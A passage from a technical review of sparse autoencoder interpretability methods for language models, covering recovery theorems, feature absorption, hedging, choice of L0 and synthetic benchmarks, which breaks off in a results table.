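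The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, allows small dictionaries and imperfect reconstruction. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which factor i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all factors beyond the m most common. Consider a dictionary with m directions that uses at most K at a time, and whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Then there is a constant C such that the dictionary recovers both the direction and the activations of every factor with

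pᵢ ≥ C·T(m).

C depends on how close the match must be, but not on m or M. A small dictionary should therefore contain the most common true factors, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones.

The theorem requires the factors to follow what Peng and colleagues call a regular distribution. In such a distribution, exactly K factors are active on every input. When one factor is active, each other factor has at least a fixed probability ρ of being inactive. For each set of active factors, every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 has a probability density within fixed limits.

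How many factors the theorem covers depends on how quickly factors become rare. If pᵢ falls as 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the first √(m/C) factors. For an SAE with 131,072 latents, that is about 362 factors if C = 1 and 114 if C = 10. If there are a million factors and pᵢ falls only as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, T(m) for the same SAE is about twice the share of the most common factor. The theorem then covers no factors unless C is below one half. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction of the factors in simulations, so the bound is probably far from tight.

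The third theorem allows one factor to imply another. It covers families made up of a parent, such as "food", and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough, a dictionary recovers when each of its three factors is active. Here T(m) is replaced by the corresponding sum over all families beyond the m/3 most common. The dictionary need not recover the factors' directions, because of the freedom shown in the potato example.

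That example raised the parent's strength. The opposite change lowers the parent's strength and adds some of its direction to the child's. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. Without this assumption, the parent latent could be inactive wherever the child was active, which is called feature absorption. Peng and colleagues found restricted versions of the proofs themselves, used AI to extend them, and checked the theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

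### Whether language meets the conditions

Text violates some of these conditions. Richness requires every set of K factors to occur together, but no ordinary passage is at once Korean prose, a DNA sequence and a base64 string. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition, that each factor appears with a sufficiently varied set of other factors, is much more plausible. For example, Arabic script appears in news, poetry and web addresses, which may have little else in common.

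Implications between concepts are a more serious problem because they are common. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs among the 131,072 latents of their largest SAE on Google's Gemini embedding model. One chain ran from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Pairs of latents don't prove that the true factors have the same structure, but if the latents resemble the factors at all, the regularity condition fails for many factors. The hierarchical theorem covers a simpler case than this three-level chain, one parent with two children.

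The condition on strengths is also doubtful. The second theorem requires strengths that spread over a whole range, but a factor that records whether a token is the prefix "al-" may only be on or off. To simplify the proof, Peng and colleagues required every input to have the same number of active factors.

Because of these failures, nobody can cite the theorems as a guarantee for a particular language model. Recovery may still succeed, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Checking the conditions directly would require knowing the true factors, which are what the researcher is trying to find. Peng and colleagues instead derived predictions from the theory and tested them on real SAEs.

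### What a one-layer encoder can compute

The uniqueness theorems allow any method of finding the strengths, but an SAE has to compute them with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed SAEs of this kind in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. To keep the mathematics tractable, they dropped the offsets and the L1 penalty and used the same directions for encoding and decoding. If the true directions form simple shapes such as opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error, but an SAE with this dictionary can still get the strengths wrong.

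In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three factors share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the first factor seem strongest instead of the second. Cui and colleagues call this reduction in strength feature shrinking. No other method could do better from this vector alone, because its second coordinate is only the difference between 1.0 and 0.8.

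The paper's example of feature vanishing uses the triangle, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, losing the second and third factors for different reasons. Equal amounts of the three arrows cancel, so the vector is the same as for strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and no method can recover the third factor from it. The second factor is lost only because of the encoder. A method that looked for two non-negative strengths would find exactly 0.4 and 0.2, but the encoder measures how far the vector reaches along each arrow and gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3.

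These errors disappear if no two factors are active at once. Cui and colleagues proved that the SAE recovers the true factors as the chance that any given factor is active goes to zero, provided that no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. This solution is also unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as factors.

People expect language models to be far from meeting either condition. A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d directions with no acute angles between them, so a 512-dimensional layer could hold only 1,024 factors. The factors must also be extremely sparse relative to their number. If 4,096 independent factors each appear on one token in a thousand, a token has about four active factors on average, and only about 8% of tokens have one or none. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues gave less weight in the reconstruction loss to dimensions that mix more factors.

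A one-layer encoder cannot avoid such errors by learning better weights. O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved this for any set of factors that outnumbers the dimensions, if two or more can be active together. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces with one fixed formula and the best codes that a search for each input could find. Their proof goes as follows:

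1. Before the cut-off, each latent's value is a linear function of the activation vector. The value for two factors together is therefore the sum of the values for each one alone.
2. When factor 1 is active alone at strength 1, latent 1 must have the value 1. When factors 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, latent 1 must still have the value 1.
3. So factor 2 must contribute exactly zero to latent 1. The same holds for every pair of factors.
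4. Each factor then affects only its own latent, so the values before the cut-off vary in as many independent ways as there are factors. But they come from an activation vector with fewer dimensions, which is impossible.

The argument depends on the linear step, so changing the cut-off to TopK or JumpReLU does not remove the problem. But it applies only to recovering exact strengths, not to identifying which factors are active. In the triangle, for example, two equally active factors come out at half strength but are still correctly identified.

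O'Neill and Klindt measured the gap on artificial data with 16 factors in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Given the true dictionary, encoders with an extra layer produced strengths that correlated nearly 10% better with the true ones, and optimising the strengths separately for each input did better still. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, classical sparse coding recovered both the strengths and the directions about 10% better than the SAE, so a weak encoder can also lead to a worse dictionary.

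O'Neill and Klindt also used GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to test part of Bricken and colleagues' worry about strong encoders. They compared an SAE with a version that had a more powerful encoder. Another model could explain 200 latents from each about equally well, and the stronger encoder had a lower reconstruction error (0.051 against 0.062, with about 40 active latents in both). This makes strong encoders look less risky, but readable latents could still represent something that later layers don't use.

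The gap also weakens the link between the recovery principle and real SAEs. The principle assumes that the SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest error possible with any encoder. As the dictionary's size approaches the number of true factors, that lowest error falls to zero, but the error of a one-layer encoder doesn't. The assumption is more plausible when the dictionary is far too small, because missing factors then cause most of the error whichever encoder is used.

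### Whether training finds the right dictionary

Even if the true dictionary has the lowest loss, training may stop at a dictionary with higher loss. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proved that a modified training method reaches the true directions. The method controls sparsity by adjusting each latent's threshold until the latent fires at a chosen rate.

One uniqueness result doesn't require knowing the number of factors. It assumes that each input contains only a small, fixed number of factors and that their directions are almost perpendicular. Any two factors must also rarely occur together, meaning that among inputs containing one, the share that also contain the other is much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of factors. Any dictionary that meets these conditions then contains approximations of the true directions, although it may represent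 one factor with several latents, as in feature splitting.

The proof about training uses a simplified version of the method and random directions. Training starts with so many random latents that, for every factor, at least one lies closer to that factor than to any other. A fixed negative offset makes this latent fire rarely, but much more often when its factor is present than when it is absent. Each training step moves the latent towards the inputs on which it fires, and this brings it closer to its factor because the factor is over-represented in those inputs. After a fixed number of steps, every true direction has a latent that almost matches it.

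Chen and colleagues made each latent's contribution to the output vanishingly small so that the latents would not affect one another. With contributions this small, the theorem needs about a million latents per factor if each input contains three equally strong factors and each latent fires on 1% of inputs. In simulations with ordinary output sizes, at most three per factor were enough. The theorem leaves out a useful interaction between latents. Once one latent has learned a factor, it removes that factor from the reconstruction error, so training no longer pushes the other latents to learn it.

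The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice as well as in the proof. In a simulation with 256 factors, where the limit of 1/√n is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level. With 10,000 factors, the limit would be 1%. Concepts in language can easily exceed this, because a concept that implies another occurs with it 100% of the time.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) addresses the more modest question of when two separately trained SAEs must agree. Researchers can check agreement without knowing the true factors. Agreement doesn't prove that either SAE is right, but if their dictionaries differ, at least one is wrong.

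A stable dictionary provably does not guarantee that two SAEs agree about which factors are present. Suppose both SAEs have the same three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and may use two at a time. The vector (2, 1) is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so each SAE could choose a different one.

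Their positive theorem replaces the condition on every possible combination of directions with one on the combinations that occur. For any two inputs, the directions of all latents active on either input must be close to perpendicular as a group. Researchers can estimate this from a trained SAE, unlike the spark. If this condition holds, the latents appear in varied enough combinations and strengths, and the reconstruction error is small on almost every input, the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and strengths. The remaining differences go to zero as the reconstruction error does.

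Nelson and colleagues then changed the SAE to fit the theory. They allowed negative strengths, added a loss term that favours nearly perpendicular directions, and gave the encoder five steps to correct its first estimate. On artificial data with 4,096 factors in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between matched directions from separate runs rose from 0.61 for a standard TopK SAE to 0.999. The overlap between the sets of active latents rose from 11% to 99.7%. Part of this gain came from the data, in which factors could have negative strengths. A standard SAE needs two latents to represent such a factor, but it had only one per factor.

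The full method did not help on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Its similarity between directions was 0.80 and its overlap was 38%, compared with 0.81 and 40% for the standard SAE. Just allowing negative strengths worked best, with a similarity of 0.87 and an overlap of 63%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full method's result to the difficulty of training the stronger encoder, which reconstructed the activations better but gave less consistent results between runs.

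Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few fixed directions. The artificial data were exactly such sums, and the full method reconstructed them almost perfectly, with an error of 0.001. On Pythia its error was 0.148, so the theorem, which requires a small error, guarantees little there. We cannot tell from this experiment whether training failed or the assumption, which all the recovery theorems share, is false for Pythia. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops this assumption and studies which dictionaries are optimal for data that sparse factors may not have generated.

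## How the training objective merges, splits and absorbs factors

Even if the activation vectors are exact sparse sums of true factors, the data are unlimited and training finds the lowest possible loss, a dictionary can be wrong because wrong latents sometimes have a lower loss than the right ones. Which mistakes lower the loss depends on how the factors occur together, how many latents the SAE has and how many of them may be active at once.

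### Absorption

Let a be the direction of a parent factor, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a child factor, such as "the word *short*". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The child never appears without the parent. On 10% of inputs the activation vector is a, on 5% it is a + c, and on the rest it is zero. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct all of these vectors exactly in two ways:

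| | Share of inputs | Values of the true latents | Values of the absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | 10% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Input a + c | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Expected L1 | | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Expected L0 | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The true latents have decoder directions a and c. In the absorbed version, the first latent still has direction a, but its encoder computes ReLU((a − c)·x), which is 1 when the input contains only a and 0 when it contains both a and c. The second latent has direction (a + c)/√2 and takes the value √2 when the child factor, c, is present, so it reconstructs both factors by itself.

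The absorbed version has a lower penalty and the same reconstruction error, so training should favor it. But its "parent" latent fails to fire on a third of the inputs where the parent is present. The latent's direction is exactly right and it never fires without the parent, so only a test of sensitivity would reveal these misses.

More data wouldn't help, because the shares in the table are already the true probabilities. More latents wouldn't help either, because no dictionary of any size can reconstruct the data exactly with a lower L1 penalty. Every decoder direction has length 1, so the latents' values can't add up to less than the length of the vector they rebuild, and the absorbed latents reach this minimum on both kinds of input. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorems, which require strengths that vary. Here the strengths are fixed, and a + c behaves like a single direction.

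Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and proved that the penalty falls steadily on the way to it. Their proof gives the first latent the encoder a − δc and the second the decoder direction c + δa, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is exact for every δ. If the parent appears alone with probability p₁₀ and with the child with probability p₁₁, the expected penalty is p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ). Any small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, and training has no barrier to cross. (The proof does not rescale the second direction to length 1, but the penalty still falls steadily if one does.)

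The same paper tested the idea on artificial data with four perpendicular factors and four latents. When the factors were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one factor appeared only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed pair and left the other two factors intact. Absorption became partial under more realistic conditions:

- When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent fired at only 0.22 on an input where both factors had strength 1. It was silent when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.
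- When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, instead of 1.

The first result shows why Peng and colleagues had to assume that a child factor can be stronger than its parent. The absorbing latent adds both factors in a fixed ratio. The parent latent can add more of the parent factor but can't remove any, so full absorption causes reconstruction errors if the child is often stronger than its parent.

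Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents does not remove the incentive for absorption. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²R* that full absorption uses one latent where the true description needs two, which leaves room under the limit for another latent. Chanin and colleagues saw clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE that could use two latents per input, on data with an average of about 2.1 active factors.

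### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using a word's first letter as the parent factor because they could check whether it was present. They gave the model prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the activation vector at the new word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activation vectors best indicates a property.

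For each letter, the probe was compared with the most similar latent from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. No SAE matched the probes. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be specific but insensitive, and those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to be the reverse.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", although the probe classified this word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

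Chanin and colleagues then ablated the latents one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the right letter fell relative to the average score of the wrong ones. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses a general first-letter direction for "short", and that the SAE had moved that direction into the latent for the word.

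To measure how often this happens, they first collected all the latents that together tracked a letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent. Such a word counted as a case of absorption if it met two conditions:

1. The latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
2. Its effect exceeded that of the next latent by at least 1.0 in the model's output scores.

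The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe got right. It rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, and varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to the position where it writes its answer.

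Absorption affects editing. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by zeroing the latent for the true letter and raising the latent for another. This often worked in the best SAEs, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. The edits worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to partial and shared absorption and applied it to seven SAE designs. Larger dictionaries had more absorption in every design, although the increase was slight for Matryoshka SAEs. A higher L0 reduced absorption.

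### Splitting and combinations

Splitting can be the extreme case of absorption. If the parent is "punctuation mark", it never appears alone, because every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or some other specific mark. With enough latents, an SAE can give each kind of mark a latent that includes the parent's direction, which leaves nothing for the general latent to reconstruct. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses this example and notes that the model may still rely on the general concept even though the dictionary no longer has a latent for it.

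In the first-letter experiments, one Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues counted a split whenever adding one more latent to a classifier raised its F1 score by more than 0.03. They considered these splits fairly harmless, because a researcher can easily find both latents and add them. The exceptions that absorption creates are harder to find because they follow no obvious rule.

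Sparsity can also favour latents for combinations of factors that don't imply each other, such as "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that this may leave rarer factors without latents. For example, suppose an SAE has three latents, and the activations contain three perpendicular factors, all of strength 1. Factors 1 and 2 each appear alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 10%. The SAE could learn one latent per factor, or it could learn "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 and 2 together", which leaves no latent for factor 3.

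Ignoring factor 3 causes an error whenever it appears, but the combined latent reduces the penalty whenever factors 1 and 2 appear together. With λ = 0.2, the wrong dictionary has the lower loss if factor 3 appears in fewer than about 1.3% of inputs. With λ = 0.02, the threshold falls to about 0.12%. Many real concepts, such as Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' data, are about that rare.

A fourth latent would solve the problem in this example. But if the strengths of factors 1 and 2 vary, the SAE can use extra latents for different ratios of the two, so Till doubted that a larger dictionary would solve the problem in general.

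Bricken and colleagues conjectured that larger dictionaries approach a set of very fine true features. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while their SAE with 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Till suggested instead that the true factors could be "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", and that larger dictionaries have room for more combinations of them. Both explanations predict clusters of similar latents that become finer as the dictionary grows, so splitting alone is not evidence for either.

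In practice, SAEs don't always merge or split factors as such arguments predict. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes experiments on artificial data with nested pairs of factors, which should force an SAE to merge them. No merging occurred, even when every factor belonged to a nested pair, and splitting appeared in only 5 of 20 runs with 512 latents. But the SAEs did not find the true factors. They reconstructed the data well with codes about ten times as dense as the true ones, so arguments about the best sparse description are a poor guide to what such SAEs learn.

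### Hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both parent and child. If the SAE has too few, the reconstruction term causes a different error. Suppose the inputs are the same, with a alone on 10% and a + c on 5%, but the SAE has only one latent and we ignore the offsets. If the latent's direction is a, it misses c whenever the child appears, and the expected squared error is 0.05. Tilting the direction 22.5 degrees towards c reduces the error to its minimum of 0.029. The best single latent therefore blends the two, with about 0.41 units of the child for every unit of the parent.

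Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this error and showed that it doesn't require one factor to imply the other. They trained an SAE with one latent on data with two factors, and the result depended on how the factors were related:

- When they were independent, the latent learned the first factor correctly, although the SAE's decoder offset picked up some of the second.
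- When they were positively correlated, the latent included some of the second factor, unless the L1 penalty was high enough to prevent it.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second factor, and a higher penalty did not help.

With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated factors correctly. Hedging therefore gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, while absorption gets worse as it grows. No dictionary size avoids both problems if some factors imply others and the model has more factors than the SAE has latents.

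To look for hedging in language models, the same paper added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of what the new latents now represent, whereas absorption would mainly change their encoders. On Gemma 2 2B, the old decoder directions changed more along the new latents' directions than along random ones at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536. The effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. Random directions are a weak control because trained latents point in directions where activations vary most, and ordinary training noise may move the old latents in those directions too.

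In one case, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in these and other kinds of link. The theory predicts this parent–child relationship.

### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can also hedge if it is allowed to use too few of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial data with 50 perpendicular factors, of which 11 were active on an average input. An SAE with 50 latents learned the factors exactly at an L0 of 11 and still learned many of them at an L0 of 18, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of factors.

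They then built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. About eleven factors are active at once, so five correct latents cannot represent more than half of them. A mixed latent can include a little of the missing factors that usually occur with its own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a smaller experiment with five factors, two of them active on average. They started training from the correct solution and set the L0 to 1.8. Training moved the latents away from the true factors, so the mismatch was not due to a failure to find them.

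This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs better at each L0. Below the true L0, researchers who did this would reject the correct dictionary. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the true factors.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed estimating it from the decoder. On any input, most factors are absent. If the latents match the factors and the factors' directions are nearly perpendicular, most decoder directions should therefore be nearly perpendicular to the activation vector. Mixed latents overlap with it more often. The method has four steps:

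1. Train SAEs with a range of L0 values.
2. For each SAE, compute (x − b_d)·dⱼ for every latent j and every input x in a batch of b inputs.
3. Sort all these numbers from largest to smallest and record the one at position n × b, with n about half the number of latents.
4. Choose the L0 at which the recorded number is lowest, or the point just before it rises sharply on the low side.

On the artificial data, the minimum was at the true value of 11. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best there, across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may be more mixed than they need to be.

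The estimate of 200 is less certain than the result on artificial data, where all factors were perpendicular and there was no superposition. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the lowest score lay in a long, nearly flat region at L0 values well above the sharp rise. In an SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that an L0 of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise across their tests, and that a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret.

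### Failures from the objective, the order of learning and the encoder

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 ICML paper, studies which directions capture the most of what an SAE has not yet reconstructed, counting only the part above the sparsity threshold. A direction that matches no single factor can capture more than one that matches a true factor, so merging and splitting follow from the objective itself, even with unlimited data.

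The paper attributes absorption, and some differences between training runs, to the order in which latents develop. Each latent changes what remains for the next one to explain. In the example with a and a + c, if the first latent learns a, the unexplained part of a + c is c, the child, which the second latent can then learn correctly. If the first latent learns a + c, only the inputs with the parent alone remain, and the second latent learns to fire on just those. But order cannot be the whole explanation, because the absorbed pair has the lower L1 loss whichever latent develops first, so an SAE that starts with the correct pair can still drift towards absorption.

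The third source is the one-layer encoder, which may be too simple to detect when a factor is present, even if the objective favours the true direction.

### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have proposed a remedy for each of these failures, but most of the remedies have a cost or leave part of the problem in place:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Measured result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
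| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | Absorption and splitting | Karvonen and colleagues found margins of 30–40% over other designs on tests including absorption | Worse reconstruction and more hedging |
| Nested dictionaries with smaller weights on the inner levels | Hedging that nesting causes | Chanin and colleagues found better scores on several tests than with equal weights or no nesting | No single weighting suits every pair of factors |
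| Penalty on similar decoder directions | Latents for combinations | In a small trial by a reader of Till's post, the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 | Separates true factors that really are similar |
| Penalty across a batch of inputs | Absorption and splitting | Jin and colleagues found less of both, with reconstruction preserved | Can leave some absorption in place |
| Choosing L0 from the decoder | Hedging from a low L0 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered the true value on artificial data | Requires training many SAEs |

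A Matryoshka SAE's loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all its nested dictionaries. In the running example, if the innermost dictionary contains only the parent latent and absorption makes that latent silent on a + c, the dictionary reconstructs nothing there and its expected error is 0.10. If the latent fires, the error is 0.05. This difference can outweigh the amount by which absorption lowers the rest of the loss. But a latent that blends a and c would reduce the inner error further, to 0.029, which is why nesting encourages hedging.

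Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent latent's encoder, and hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two cancel by changing the weight of the inner errors. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, with five nested levels, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked best on most tests.

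The advantage of nesting also depends on L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs above an L0 of 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 at about 200. Part of the benefit may therefore come from offsetting an L0 that is too low, but nobody has tested this directly.

Jin and colleagues compute their penalty across a batch of inputs. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared values over the batch, then add up the results for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In a batch with ten inputs a and five inputs a + c, the penalty is √15 + √5 = 6.11 for the true latents and √10 + √10 = 6.32 for the fully absorbed ones, so it now favors the true latents.

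However, the penalty is lower still, at 5.84, for partial absorption with δ = 0.41. In general, the minimum lies at δ = 1/(1 + √R), where R is the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, divided by the child's total squared strength. Jin and colleagues measured a median R of about 82 in their SAEs, which puts the minimum at about 0.10. For a typical pair, minimising the penalty alone would therefore remove most of the absorption but not all of it.

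Much of the evidence that these remedies reduce absorption comes from the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, uses it too. A design that keeps 26 letter latents intact may not do the same for concepts unrelated to spelling, such as deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to other families of concepts. But any such test requires researchers to name the parent concept in advance and label examples of it, so it cannot detect the absorption of a factor nobody has thought of.

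## Tests in which the right answer is known

The first-letter experiments checked SAEs against one property that researchers had chosen in advance. With artificial data, researchers can check an SAE against every factor, because they choose the factors and build the activation vectors from them. They then train the SAE on the vectors alone. An SAE that succeeds on such data may still fail on a language model, whose activations may have a different structure. Failure is more informative, because the data are exactly the sparse sums that SAEs assume.

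### Good reconstruction with almost no recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. The SAEs had the right number of latents (3,200) and the right target L0 (20). The researchers then checked whether each true direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one decoder direction.

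When all the factors were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of the 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a dictionary unrelated to the true factors could explain about 90% of the variance, given a good enough search for the right latents on each input. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Doing this twenty times, each time on what remains, would leave roughly a tenth of the original squared length.

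The test is also very hard. When k of m factors are active, stable sparse codes need a constant times k ln(m/k) dimensions. If we take the constant to be 1, as a rough rule, this test needs 20 × ln(3,200/20), or about 102 dimensions, and it has 100. Even a strong method given the true directions might therefore struggle to identify the active factors.

Identifying the active factors is even harder for a one-layer encoder. Suppose all strengths are 1 and the encoder measures the vector's component along each true direction. The 20 active factors overlap slightly with all the others, so an absent factor gets a random reading with a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent factors then have readings above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present factors.

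This difficulty could explain why an SAE fails to detect factors on individual inputs. It can't fully explain why three designs missed the directions, because TopK found nearly all of them in the same kind of data. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it limits the number of active latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The 99.9% measures only directions, not whether the TopK latents fired on the right inputs.

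In a second version of the test, the most common factor appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the factors and the others 7–9%, mostly those that appeared most often.

These percentages count every factor equally. The most common 43% of factors account for almost 99% of the times any factor is active, and the most common 7–9% account for 50–59%. An SAE that recovered only the common factors would describe a typical input much better than its recovery score suggests, but it would be little help to someone looking for a rare factor, such as one for deception.

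### Reconstruction with too many active latents

In the nested-pair experiments of *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, SAEs failed on a problem that should be easier. There were 256 factors in 64 dimensions, and the average number active per input was at most about 8, so by the rough rule, 28 dimensions should be enough. To pass, an SAE needed a separate latent for every factor, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and none of the 200 trained SAEs passed. No setting recovered more than 3.6% of the factors on average, although reconstruction was nearly perfect.

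The number of active latents helps explain this. In the SAEs with 256 latents, between 75 and 123 were active on an average input, counting even tiny values. Since 64 independent directions can describe any vector in a 64-dimensional space, accurate reconstruction with so many latents is almost no evidence that the directions are right.

The result held up in two further tests. Doubling the training time of the SAEs in the best setting raised the typical similarity between a factor and its closest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. Of another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the more usual way on small batches, 2,200 had enough latents to recover every factor, but none did. However, all these SAEs had a plain ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, and all the data came from one set of random directions. A design that fixes L0 couldn't have used so many latents, though fixing L0 alone does not guarantee recovery,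 as the BatchTopK SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues show.

### A larger and more realistic benchmark

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a test with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions and about 34 factors active at a time. The most common factors appear on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. About two thirds of the factors belong to parent–child trees in which siblings never appear together, and factors in general are weakly correlated. By the rough rule, about 210 dimensions would be enough, less than a third of the number the test has.

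They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents on it, because a language model probably has more factors than any SAE has latents. Each latent gets an F1 score for how well its activity predicts the presence of its closest factor. The best of five designs, the Matryoshka SAE, averaged about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common factors. The SAEs therefore failed to extract some information that a linear method could read from the activation vectors. The comparison may overstate the SAEs' performance, because factors that aren't the closest match for any latent don't lower their average.

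A matching pursuit SAE, which selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next, explained the most variance but recovered the true factors poorly. The Matryoshka SAE explained less variance but recovered the factors better. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the factors into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAE explained more variance and recovered the factors less well. They suggest that a more powerful encoder can use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its reconstruction error.

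### With enough latents, recovery can be good

That explanation may hold only for dictionaries that are too small. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each factor, on a slightly simplified version of the benchmark. They paired latents with factors one to one and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

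| Method | Average similarity | F1 on the rarest quarter of factors | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
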